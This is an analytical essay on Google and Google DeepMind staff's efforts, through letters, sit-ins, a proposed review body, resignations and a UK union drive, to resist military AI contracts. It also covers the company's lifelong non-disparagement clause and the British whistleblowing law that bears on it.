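About 200 people at Google DeepMind, or 5% of its staff, signed the letter of May 2024. According to TIME, they wanted the leadership to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, cut off any military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and create a body to prevent future military use. Lila Ibrahim's assurance on weapons and surveillance a month later was the closest they got to an answer. In August, signatories told TIME that they had received no meaningful response. Six months later, Google deleted its bans on weapons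 and surveillance.

The April 2026 letter, which had over 600 signatures, made the simpler demand that Pichai refuse all classified military work. It almost certainly came too late to influence anyone, because Google signed the deal within hours.

Six hundred is also a small number for Google. In 2018, roughly 4,000 of Alphabet's approximately 85,000 employees, or nearly one in 20, signed the protest against Project Maven. Alphabet has more than doubled in size since then, and only about one employee in 300 signed the 2026 letter. Staff will still sign petitions in large numbers when their own jobs are at stake. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) reported on a July petition with more than seven times as many names as the Pentagon letter.

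This comparison probably exaggerates the decline in opposition. The Maven petition kept collecting signatures for weeks after newspapers reported it, while the 2026 letter lost its purpose on the day it came out. Some employees may also have agreed with only part of the letter. Alex Turner, who signed it, did not think refusing all classified contracts was the right line to draw, but he preferred it to having no line.

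### Sit-ins and dismissals

On 16 April 2024, Google employees in the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at the company's New York office and in the Sunnyvale, California, office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. They demanded that Google drop Project Nimbus and stayed for more than eight hours, until police arrested nine of them.

Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week. The campaign group put the total at over 50 and said some had only been standing nearby. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed had been personally involved in disruptive activity inside its buildings. Pichai told staff the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. Some of the dismissed workers complained to the US National Labor Relations Board that Google had retaliated against lawful protest.

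Google kept the contract and fired the protesters. It had a reasonable case for firing those who occupied an executive's office, since few employers would tolerate that for any cause. Its case for firing bystanders was weaker, if the group's account of them is right.

The sit-ins got Project Nimbus into newspapers that had ignored it. They also made later campaigners more careful. When Turner began planning his own campaign in early 2026, he ruled out sit-ins and strikes because he assumed Google's executives had prepared for them.

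### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner first opposed Google's sales to US immigration agencies, after federal officers shot dead Renée Good and Alex Pretti in January 2026. He widened the campaign when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use". His account of how staff tried to stop the agreement is the most detailed, but it is one-sided because most of the executives in it have not given their versions.

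Turner reasoned that Google could easily replace 100 ordinary engineers but not a few stars. The biggest star was Jeff Dean, Google's Chief Scientist and joint leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and had publicly criticised the immigration agencies. Turner thought Pichai might listen if Dean told him he would leave over a bad contract.

In late February, Turner posted a message in a Google DeepMind discussion channel urging the company to stand by Anthropic, which the Pentagon was then threatening. More than 125 people responded with a heart. Turner understood that Google frowned on organising in large channels, so he noted their names and wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, he and a few friends had about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to fight for them. The petition sought protection from surveillance for Americans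 only, to match Anthropic's demands. Turner later regretted this, thinking he had conceded too much before any negotiation began.

On 9 March, Dean signed an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of people outside a lawsuit. The brief supported Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon and argued that Anthropic's worries were legitimate, even though the signatories worked for its competitors. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed, eight of them through Turner. He also asked Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name, as Microsoft did, but Google did not file one.

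This was the most visible result of Turner's campaign, because a senior Google executive had publicly taken a side while the company stayed silent. On 18 March, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because they remembered that it had dropped Project Maven after staff protests. A former official said the brief had added to their concern. Some in the administration feared that Google might sign and then back out again.

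### The contract Turner proposed

Turner had used his holiday to write a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It ruled out AI targeting without human control and profiling people without reason to suspect them, but allowed uses such as missile defence. It also provided for audits that would preserve military secrecy. He says that experts in military and surveillance law read it and that one called it "actually pretty good".

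The main safeguard inside Google was a seven-member review body. In rough outline, the Chief Scientist would have appointed the members, with two seats for Google Cloud, and members would have stood aside only from deals they had worked on themselves. If Google Cloud had wanted to sell Gemini to an army, for example, the body could have delayed the contract by at most ten days while it studied the deal, and would then have advised the Chief Scientist and Pichai in private.

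Pichai could ignore the advice, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would show when he did. To abolish the body, he would have to give notice and disclose any breaches it had found that Google had not yet fixed. Turner also included a few provisions he expected to lose in negotiation, such as a right to take a dispute to Alphabet's board.

The design was modest, which was probably its best feature. Google Cloud would still have had a say and lost little time, and no committee could have vetoed a sale. Its weakness was that the only penalty would have been embarrassment, which could have come as much as a year after the army started using the model. The body also depended heavily on Dean. Turner wanted him to run it, but he left Google less than five months after seeing the proposal, and Pichai would presumably have chosen his successor.

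Turner brought the proposal to a lunch with Dean in California on 17 March. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body, and Turner has kept the rest of their conversation private. On 1 April, after trying for a week to go through his managers, Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it.

The two did not reply to Turner's first message. When he reminded them, one referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed keen but said an answer would take months. Turner pointed out that Google might sign at any time and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but he got no reply. Google signed less than four weeks after he had written to Hassabis.

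Turner concedes that he doesn't know why the policy staff never answered and that they may have had a legitimate reason. They might have known that the negotiations were almost over, or that the Pentagon wouldn't accept such terms. Turner also thinks the Pentagon would have refused, but he argues that Google could then have walked away. He adds that if Google had shown its independence earlier, it might have formed a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic.

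Throughout March, senior managers had assured him that the leadership also cared about these issues and would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would. As far as he could tell, it persuaded none of the managers, but it turned out to be right. The managers were apparently sincere and still could not predict what their own company would do, which matters when executives ask staff to trust them.

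### Who resigned?

Turner could not work after the signing and left. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account. In June 2026, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for security for Google's Android system, began a notice period due to run until August. He said that management had "lost its moral compass". At the time, Mayrhofer was the only other person Turner knew of who had left over the agreement.

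Two Google DeepMind researchers left in October, first Andreas Kirsch and then Liguori. Both had made their case publicly before resigning. Kirsch did so in an essay called *Trust is not Governance*, which argued against relying on the good character of executives.

Jeff Dean also left Google, in August. Nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon agreement. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, whatever Dean's reasons were, and said that Pichai had tried to keep him. Google kept the agreement despite losing its most admired engineer, but that doesn't test Turner's theory, which was about a threat to leave before Google signed. Dean left three months after the signing, for reasons nobody has stated, so Pichai had nothing to bargain over.

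The other resignations may have embarrassed Google and encouraged colleagues, but they too came after the signing, and nobody has reported that any of them changed a term of either contract.

### The union drive

Of the methods staff tried, only the union campaign could give them a lasting legal position inside the company. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would mean the union negotiating with the company on behalf of a group of staff. Most reports date the vote to April 2026, although CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) places it in May. The CWU and another union, Unite, then wrote to Google requesting recognition.

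Only people who had already joined the union could vote, so the 98% doesn't measure support among all staff. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was fair if it referred to the workforce as a whole. The CWU said that unprecedented numbers had joined in the preceding months, but didn't say how many.

Many of them joined because in 2025 Google had dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance. According to the CWU, they want an independent ethics body and the right for employees to decline projects on moral grounds. Fortune reported that the campaigners had also raised the idea of "research strikes".

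On 19 May, Google refused to recognise the unions but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's publicly funded conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that this opened 20 working days of talks, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The offer was therefore partly a way to delay that step, though it also gave the two sides a chance to settle.

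The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an earlier application by the two unions concerning Google UK. The application had evidently not succeeded by the following May, when Google told Fortune that neither Google UK nor Google DeepMind had a recognised union.

By 1 December 2026 a ballot was imminent. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) wrote that it would cover 1,200 staff and interviewed two supporters of the campaign, who asked not to be named. They had modelled the campaign partly on a deliberately leaderless Serbian student movement, a sensible choice at a company that had dismissed dozens of protesters two years earlier. They hoped more than half of the staff would vote. No result became public in the first days of December.

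They also told Steinhorn that management had become "timid" about opposing the union since Liguori went public. Steinhorn is openly sympathetic to the campaign, and her sources have an interest in appearing to be winning. But a company already in the news for restricting staff speech would plausibly avoid a second fight with its staff.

In November Google let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including the one at King's Cross in London (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). A new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, so Google conceded little.

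### How many votes does the union need?

The rules changed in the unions' favour three weeks before Google signed the Pentagon agreement. Previously, a union had to show the committee that most of the group would probably support it, then win a majority of the votes cast, with at least 40% of the whole group voting for it. Since 6 April 2026, it has needed only a majority of the votes cast, according to the British government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*.

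In a group of 1,200, the old 40% rule would have required 480 votes in favour. If only 500 people voted, 300 of them for the union, the union would have lost before April 2026. It would win under the new rule, which would require only 251 of those 500 votes.

It still needs a minimum number of members before it can apply. In February, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) put that minimum at 10% of the group, which would be 120 people here, and noted that ministers had gained the power to lower it to as little as 2%.

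The organisers want a turnout of over 50%, although the law does not require it. This is presumably because a narrow win on a low turnout, though valid, would be a weak basis for confronting one of the world's richest companies.

### Could a union negotiate about military contracts?

Google DeepMind's management says staff could negotiate only about things like hours and holidays, not about which contracts the company takes on. This is largely correct as a description of what the law requires.

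When the Central Arbitration Committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays, and it doesn't have to agree to anything. A union that won the ballot therefore couldn't make Google discuss Project Nimbus. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support bargaining on only those three subjects. Google used the same list when it turned the unions down in May, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

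Google can discuss more than this if it wants to, because British law lets an employer and a union agree to bargain about other matters, including how work is shared out and what duties employees have. A right of moral refusal fits easily among these matters because it concerns what a particular person can be told to do. That makes it a much more realistic demand than an ethics body with power over sales to armies, which does not fit easily because it would decide what the company sells.

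Giving every engineer in London the right to refuse military projects would also achieve less. Liguori could not have used that right against Project Nimbus, because nobody had asked her to work on it. Nor would it have covered colleagues who improved Gemini, because Gemini is a general-purpose product. To keep armies from using their work, they would need a right to refuse work on Gemini itself, and Google could hardly grant that and still develop the model.

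The law on strikes raises a similar difficulty, because a British union is protected from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as terms, conditions or duties. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not an employment dispute and blocked the action. Lord Denning suggested that the union might have done better if it had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. In a later case, Lord Cross doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by asking for a new term.

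A strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon agreement would probably face the same objection as the Cup Final protest. A strike for a right of moral refusal would have a better chance, especially if members could point to work they had personally been told to do.

Recognition could still matter indirectly, because Google would have to meet regularly with elected staff representatives, who could raise other subjects even if Google declined to negotiate on them. Steinhorn reports that Google DeepMind worries about losing researchers, whose skills are scarce, and that it has made no layoffs in years. Liguori told her that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that their makers "cannot afford strikes", but added that a strike was not close. She may be overestimating how much a strike in London could affect the Pentagon, since a copy of Gemini already running on a military network would presumably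 keep working, though later versions might be late.

This leverage may not last. Some of the staff told Steinhorn they wanted to unionise before companies could say automation had made researchers replaceable too.

### Why did protest work in 2018 and not in 2026?

The decline in signatures is part of the explanation, but how much Google would lose by agreeing to the protesters' demands probably matters more. In 2018, protesters asked Google to let a small contract lapse. Diane Greene, who then ran Google Cloud, told staff it was worth only $9 million. Google could finish the work and decline to renew without losing much, and the Pentagon did not threaten to punish it.

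By April 2026, if Google refused, it risked the treatment Anthropic had just received. It also had a far larger cloud business to protect and no longer had a published rule against weapons that staff could cite.

Project Nimbus was even harder to stop, because Google had already signed away most of its freedom to withdraw. Staff demanded in 2024 that Google drop the project. The company might have been able to do that easily in early 2021, before it won the contract, but most of those staff did not know about it then.

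The timing of a protest may therefore matter as much as its size. Staff have the best chance before a contract is signed or when it comes up for renewal, but big contracts are usually secret beforehand and last for years. For this reason, Turner started his campaign two months before the signing, which was unusually early, but it still failed.

Staff also had more reason to fear losing their jobs in 2026 than in 2018, because Google had since carried out large layoffs and dismissed about 50 people over the sit-ins. An employee with a mortgage or a work visa could reasonably decide that signing was not worth the risk.

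The report that Pentagon officials hesitated is the best evidence that protest had any effect on the agreement. It suggests that the protests of 2018 still influenced a customer eight years later. But the hesitation lasted only weeks, and it may have done some harm. Officials who feared that staff would make Google back out may have had another reason to insist on terms that gave Google no veto. This is speculation, and the Pentagon was already demanding similar terms from every supplier.

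Perhaps no protest, however large, would have succeeded against a government willing to blacklist a company. Nobody has tested this, because the public protest involved about 0.3% of the workforce and the one executive who might have forced a decision apparently did not threaten to leave.

### Is it better to stay or to leave?

Liguori took part in the union campaign until she resigned, and she encourages the people still at Google to speak out and organise. She told Steinhorn that regulation of AI cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology develop before anyone else does. Her remark that no good technology can come from inside such companies seems to leave little reason to stay, but it is compatible with her support for organising if it is about what the companies build and not about what employees can do to restrain them.

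That is an argument for some critics to stay. An employee can vote in the union ballot, sign internal letters, refuse a task and notice things that outsiders would miss. Liguori gave up all of this about six weeks before the vote was due. If many critics resign, the remaining workforce will object less. For example, a union that would have won a ballot by 310 to 290 would lose if 21 of its supporters resigned beforehand.

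Critics with senior jobs can do more. Someone on Google's internal review seems to have helped stop the company's entry to the drone contest, and Dean's signature on the brief for Anthropic mattered because he was still Google's Chief Scientist. Employees who resign also lose the leverage they had from threatening to leave.

Turner replies that people who stay at a company to influence it must eventually have some influence. He thinks the Pentagon agreement was the clearest test that Google's AI staff will ever face, and the executives who had a say in decisions obtained no binding limits. He directs this criticism mainly at Hassabis, who came to rely on mutual trust and a say in decisions after failing to win DeepMind more independence. Hassabis said that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis anyway. Turner answers that an executive faces the same crisis with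 worse incentives, including company shares and friendships with colleagues.

He is persuasive about executives. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but there is little sign of it, because the known terms are weaker than those OpenAI says it obtained. Someone who has stayed to prevent bad decisions should be able to name one they prevented, at least in private.

Whether an ordinary engineer does more good by staying or leaving depends on what they would do if they stayed. One who organises colleagues probably does more good inside, at least until the ballot is over. One who disapproves but says nothing has no more influence than someone who has left, and is still improving the product. Leaving also frees people to speak. Liguori's public criticism put pressure on Google that contributed to its retreat over the gag clause, which is more than her eight months of internal protest achieved.

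Some people should leave whether or not it changes anything. Liguori said she could no longer find the motivation to work, and Turner said much the same. Neither had a duty to Google or the campaign to stay in a job they could no longer bear to do.

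## What was the gag clause, and did her speaking out change it?

The clause barred Google DeepMind's UK staff from ever criticising the company, even after they left. Two weeks after Liguori resigned, Google promised not to enforce it against former employees and said its new contracts no longer extended the ban beyond employment. She very probably set off the staff protest that preceded these concessions. Her role in the concessions themselves is less certain, partly because Google has not said when it changed its contracts.

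### What the clause forbade

Most accounts paraphrase the clause, so its exact wording is hard to establish. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a ban on criticising the company publicly. It summarises a Washington Post report, for which the newspaper examined a contract and interviewed two employees. Steinhorn describes a broader ban on "sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for life".

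A ban on sharing negative opinions would stop an engineer from complaining to a friend in private, which a ban on public criticism would allow. It is also unclear whether the clause protects all of Google or only Google DeepMind. Liguori told the BBC that it stopped her from criticising Google. If it protects only Google DeepMind, much of what she has said about Project Nimbus may fall outside it, because Google Cloud sells the Nimbus services. Her remark about "ethics washing" would still break it, since that was about her own team.

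Nobody has disclosed how many people the clause covers. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many employees at the London lab signed it as a condition of being hired, which suggests that some did not. Breese says it applies to Google employees in general, but the other accounts place it at Google DeepMind in Britain, where the protest also took place.

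The clause has no end date. Liguori left Google DeepMind at 32, after working there for about three and a half years. If she lives to 85, the clause will have applied to her for more than 50 years after she left.

### How it differs from a confidentiality duty

A confidentiality duty covers only secrets, embarrassing or not, while the clause covers criticism, secret or not. Suppose a former engineer is thinking of posting three things online:

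- "Google should never have signed the Pentagon agreement." This reveals nothing private, so it breaks only the non-disparagement clause.
- The release date of an unannounced Gemini model. This is secret but not unflattering, so it breaks only the confidentiality duty.
- A private memo in which a manager brushes aside a safety warning. This breaks both.

Google could therefore delete the non-disparagement clause and still protect its research, its code and its customers' information.

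The clause also treats general warnings about AI differently from warnings about Google's own AI. A researcher can say that AI agents in general might cause serious accidents without criticising Google. Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem 'revelar a verdade sobre a IA'* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief gave such a warning in October. But a researcher who says that Google's agents are unsafe, or that Google tested them badly, is criticising the company, and insiders are best placed to give these warnings. The article also reports that few people at Google have joined the recent calls to slow AI down, which came mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic. The clause may be one reason, though Google's researchers may also disagree with those calls.

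Liguori told Steinhorn that Google has to allow criticism, and that "Criticism is not disparagement." She has a point in ordinary English, since a reviewer can find fault with a book without running it down. But a contract can define disparagement more broadly, and if hers covers all negative opinions, it covers criticism too. Some of her own remarks would count as disparagement on almost any definition. She told Ette Media that she was "so disgusted by Google", and she called the job her worst work experience in her resignation letter. Her statement is more convincing as a demand about what employers should permit than as a reading of her contract.

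Steinhorn also reports that Liguori did some research and found no other frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) with such a restrictive clause. This may well be right, but it is hard to check because these companies rarely publish their employment contracts and Steinhorn does not describe the research. The claim can only apply to the present, because in 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported, in a passage reproduced by Willison, that OpenAI's exit agreement also forbade criticism for life.

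### How the protest began

Google DeepMind's staff were wary of discussing military contracts long before the clause became an issue. In her letter, Liguori describes a "culture of censorship and intimidation" in which colleagues whispered about such subjects and looked around for cameras. She says that after she raised these subjects with her team, human resources called her into meetings for supposedly breaking internal policies, but little came of it. In February 2026 she took days off work and demonstrated outside the office.

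According to Steinhorn, who does not say with whom, Liguori shared her employment contract as part of her public resignation on 20 October. She told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the ban. On 21 October Andreas Kirsch, the researcher who had resigned earlier that month, congratulated her on social media and pointed out the restriction in staff contracts. Ette Media's article reproduces his post, so the clause was public knowledge within a day of her leaving.

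Her former colleagues then checked their own contracts. Jornal 24 Horas reports that many found the same restriction, which suggests that they had signed it without noticing or had since forgotten it. The clause therefore cannot have been why those colleagues whispered in the office. Once they knew about it, they feared that Google might sue them, according to Jornal 24 Horas, so Liguori may have frightened some of them before she helped them.

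Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal platform. Wilkins reports that some openly criticised it and compared it to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*; Jornal 24 Horas says they did so partly with emojis. Liguori had already accused her colleagues of something like Orwell's "doublethink" in her letter, so they may have taken the idea from her, although people mention Orwell in most arguments about censorship.

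The protest was small. Even 60 people would be only 5% of the 1,200 London employees the union ballot covers. But it was unusual because the participants were discussing a restriction on their own speech, which nobody could dismiss as another division's business. One of the employees who spoke anonymously to the Post said the public "wants to know and deserves to know" about AI, and that staff speaking out was often the only way people learned of its harms.

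The Washington Post published its report on Tuesday 3 November. According to Ette Media, the Post quoted a Google executive telling employees that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Breese wrote on Friday 6 November that this had happened "this week", so the executive probably spoke on 2 or 3 November. None of the retellings names the executive.

### What changed, and for whom?

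**New hires** gained the clearest right. Google told the Post that it had recently removed the part of its standard contract that continued the ban after employment. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* says that Google had begun removing the whole agreement from new contracts. This is probably a loose summary, because IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) and Radar Digital mention only the restriction after employment. A new engineer therefore probably still cannot criticise Google in public while working there, but can after leaving.

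Current staff gained the least. Their contracts did not change in early November, and the executive's promise did not apply to anyone still employed. The promise will help them if they resign, provided Google still honours it by then. An engineer hired in 2023 may now work beside one hired in November 2026 who has better terms. If the 2023 hire leaves and criticises the company, they will have to rely on the executive's word, without the contractual protection their colleague has.

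The promise also gives critics a reason to leave, because they now have to resign before they can speak publicly without breaking the clause, or at least without Google enforcing it. This is awkward for the union campaign, which needs its supporters to stay.

**Former staff** gained the most in practice, although their contracts did not change either. Liguori and Kirsch can keep giving interviews with much less fear of a lawsuit. Their protection depends partly on what Google promised, and the reports differ. Breese writes that Google "will not enforce" the clause against them. According to The A.V. Club, Google said it does not plan to enforce it, which is weaker because plans can change. Radar Digital says that Google "does not apply" it to former employees, which could describe an existing practice rather than a new decision. The executive was also speaking to current employees, so someone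 who left in 2022 presumably learned about the promise from the news and has no letter from Google to rely on.

The staff who protested wanted Google to go further and remove the ban from contracts that people had already signed, so that nobody would have to trust a statement about how it meant to use them. One told the Post that if the clause was not enforceable, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The objection is fair, because if Google never intends to use the clause against former employees, it loses nothing by deleting that part, and if it wants to keep the option, staff are right to be nervous. Such a clause can keep people quiet whether or not a British court would enforce it.

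Google may since have moved towards what they asked for. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote that the company was looking to amend the lifelong clauses in existing contracts retroactively. This does not contradict the reports of early November, since Google could have changed its position in the four weeks between. But Steinhorn gives no source, and "looking to" could mean anything from a finished draft to a remark in a meeting. Google is not known to have confirmed the plan, and no later source has settled the matter. Until Google writes to the people concerned, it is safest to assume that existing contracts are unchanged.

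### Did Liguori cause the change?

Several writers give Liguori credit, to varying degrees. Ette Media describes her in a headline as "inspiring other employees to fight gag clause". According to the summary of Breese's *‘Nice face of the devil’* (openDemocracy, 2026), her resignation "led to" Google's U-turn, while according to the summary of Breese's other profile, she only "helped force" it. Steinhorn attributes the planned amendments to her public campaigning. These claims conflate her effect on colleagues with her effect on Google's management, and the evidence for the effect on colleagues is much better.

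Her interview with Ette Media came out almost a week after the Post reported the executive's statement, so it cannot have caused Google's promise. Her resignation and October interviews came early enough to have had an effect.

The case that she prompted her colleagues to act is strong. They checked their contracts just after she said publicly what hers contained, as people would on learning that a former colleague had signed away the right to criticise their employer. Jornal 24 Horas reports that the complaints began after her interview, and Radar Digital gives much the same sequence. The two articles do not independently confirm it, because both retell the Post's report, which relied on two employees for its account of the protest. Those employees were in a good position to know, though, and Google has not disputed the sequence.

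Kirsch deserves some of the credit. A caption in IBTimes UK says that two October resignations prompted UK staff to check their contracts. One was Liguori's, and the other was almost certainly his. He also helped publicise the restriction. But he left before Liguori, and the more detailed accounts trace the contract checks to her. It seems likely that his departure made hers a bigger story and that her disclosure gave colleagues something specific to look for.

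It is harder to establish why Google's management gave way. The timing suggests that Liguori may have influenced the decision, because Google made its promise to former staff within two weeks of her resignation. Had Google been going to make the promise anyway, on a random day in 2026, the chance of it falling in those two weeks would have been about one in 26. This is only a rough guide, because the day was not random. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had also been resigning over safety in recent months, so every AI company had reason to worry about appearing to silence its staff.

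The Post's reporters may have been the most immediate cause of Google's decision. A company has to respond when it learns that a national newspaper has a copy of its lifelong ban on criticism, and the easiest response is to say that it does not enforce the ban. But without Liguori, the Post might not have had a story to investigate. Her influence was therefore probably large but indirect, through the protest and the press coverage that followed her resignation.

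The union drive alone is a less convincing explanation. Fortune was already reporting on it in May, so it does not explain why Google acted in November, and the union's public demands concerned military contracts, an ethics body and the right to refuse work, not the clause. The drive may explain why management responded so quickly, since a ballot was approaching and managers had good reason to settle a grievance that could win the union votes.

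How much Google stood to lose probably mattered as well. Protesters had failed to make it give up the Pentagon agreement or Project Nimbus, which could have lost it revenue and angered governments. This time they wanted it to give up a right that it may never have used and that might not have stood up in court. Google could concede most of that and lose almost nothing, yet it did not immediately concede all of it. Liguori told Ette Media that "even just a single person speaking out" makes a difference. Her case supports this for a demand that a company can easily meet, but it is weak evidence that the same method would work against a military contract.

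Google did not credit Liguori with the change to its contracts. A spokesperson told the Post that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and that staff could raise concerns through internal channels. A company can encourage internal discussion while forbidding outside criticism, but the statement does not explain why Google wanted the ban to last for life, or why it then removed that part from new contracts.

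The date of that removal is the biggest gap in the evidence. Google said only that the change was made "recently", in Radar Digital's paraphrase. If Google rewrote the standard contract in late October, Liguori very likely contributed to the change. If it did so in the summer, she did not cause it, and "U-turn" would be a poor description of a policy Google was already dropping. Google could settle this by giving the date. Anyone who joined Google DeepMind in London in September or early October could also settle it by checking whether their contract contains the lifelong ban.

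## Can an employer forbid criticism for life?

A British employer can put a lifelong ban on criticism in a contract but cannot use it to stop a protected disclosure, which is a report of certain kinds of wrongdoing made to the right person. A moral objection to a lawful military contract will usually not qualify. It is unclear how far such a ban is otherwise enforceable, because no English court is known to have ruled on one like Google's.

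The protection comes from the Employment Rights Act 1996. Parliament added the relevant part in 1998 after a series of scandals and disasters. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), staff in many of these cases knew that something was seriously wrong but were afraid to speak. Under section 43J, a contract term has no legal force "in so far as" it tries to stop a worker from reporting wrongdoing in this way. So if Liguori's clause forbids all criticism, section 43J removes only the part that would block protected disclosures.

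### Which wrongdoing counts

Under section 43B, the worker must disclose information, and must reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show at least one of the following:

- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
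- sexual harassment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

A report can qualify even if the worker is mistaken, as long as the worker's belief was reasonable. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who reports a colleague for stealing money that the colleague had permission to take. A rumour is not enough to make a belief reasonable.

The wrongdoing need not be the employer's. It can happen abroad and break another country's law, so a report about what the Israeli army or the Pentagon does with Google's products could qualify. Liguori also did not lose this protection by resigning. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a disclosure can qualify even if made after the job has ended.

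Since 6 April 2026, UK whistleblowing law has explicitly covered reports of sexual harassment, according to the law firm Weightmans. Workers previously had to fit such reports into another protected category, as the UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet* explains.

More changes are due in January 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026) that victims of crime would be free to speak to anyone, even if they had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Employers will also be unable to use new agreements to silence workers who experience or see harassment at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements*, a guide by the trade union law firm Thompsons, adds that this second rule also covers discrimination and applies to non-disparagement clauses, but is not retrospective. "Excepted agreements" that meet certain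 conditions can still bind a worker.

None of this would free Liguori to talk about Project Nimbus, because it is neither harassment nor a crime against her, and because she signed her contract in 2023. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, has asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to go further by applying the changes to existing agreements and protecting AI insiders. She made the request in a London lecture, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

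### Stricter conditions for going to the press

A worker who tells the employer about wrongdoing needs to meet few further conditions. One who goes to a journalist normally has to satisfy section 43G. She must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, must not speak for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. At least one of the following must also apply:

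- she reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells it or an official regulator;
- no regulator is responsible for the matter, and she reasonably believes that the employer is likely to conceal or destroy evidence;
- she has already told the employer or a regulator substantially the same thing.

A tribunal judging whether she acted reasonably considers how serious the wrongdoing is, whether it is continuing, what the employer did about any earlier report, and whether her disclosure breached a duty of confidence the employer owed to someone else. The last factor could count against a Google employee, since Google presumably owes such duties to its military customers.

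Section 43H offers another way to disclose failures of "an exceptionally serious nature", a phrase the Act does not define. It drops the extra conditions in the list above, but the worker must still believe the claim is substantially true, seek no personal gain and act reasonably. War crimes would surely be serious enough. Lewis Silkin warns that, in practice, the law rarely protects workers who go directly to the press.

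### An opinion, a fact and a leak

Liguori's remark to Ette Media that she was "so disgusted by Google" is almost certainly not a protected disclosure by itself, because it describes her feelings and contains no information about wrongdoing. Section 43J would therefore not void a clause that forbade it. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure needs enough specific factual content to be capable of showing one of the listed failures. The court also said that context matters, so a tribunal might read the remark together with the facts she gave elsewhere in the interview, but any protection would then depend on those facts.

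Her claim that Google was warned about human rights risks before it signed the Nimbus contract is much stronger, because it is specific and Google's own documents support most of it. Earlier newspaper reports of the warnings don't prevent the claim from being a disclosure, because a worker can make a disclosure by drawing someone's attention to information that person already has.

The difficulty under section 43B is that a company does not break the law by receiving a warning, or even by ignoring one. Liguori would have to connect the warning to something on the section's list, for example by arguing that Google went on to help Israel commit war crimes. She could cite the UN commission's finding of genocide as a reasonable basis for believing that the crimes took place. Her basis for believing that Google's services contributed to them is weaker, since nobody has publicly tied those services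 to a particular attack.

She might do better to rely on danger to health or safety. That heading does not require anyone to have broken a law, and "any individual" is wide enough to include people in Gaza. She could argue that the warning tends to show that Google knowingly put them in danger. However, without some limit, this argument would let every employee of an arms manufacturer claim protection for saying that its weapons are dangerous. A tribunal might therefore look for a more specific danger, such as software that misidentifies people. No known case has decided whether the ordinary risks of a lawful military contract count.

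If the claim met the test in section 43B, she would still have to justify making it to the press. It helps that she had raised Project Nimbus inside Google, but she would need to show that she had told management about the warnings specifically. A letter to her immediate team or a link in a chat channel might not be enough. Section 43H would avoid that problem if a tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed Google was contributing to war crimes.

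An engineer who sends a newspaper the classified terms of a military contract may lose whistleblower protection, because Section 43B excludes any disclosure if "the person making the disclosure commits an offence by making it". For British secrets, the main legal risk is the Official Secrets Act 1989, which applies mostly to officials and government contractors. It might not apply to an engineer in London who leaked an American contract. The US Espionage Act could, since American prosecutors have used it against people outside the United States, including Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks.

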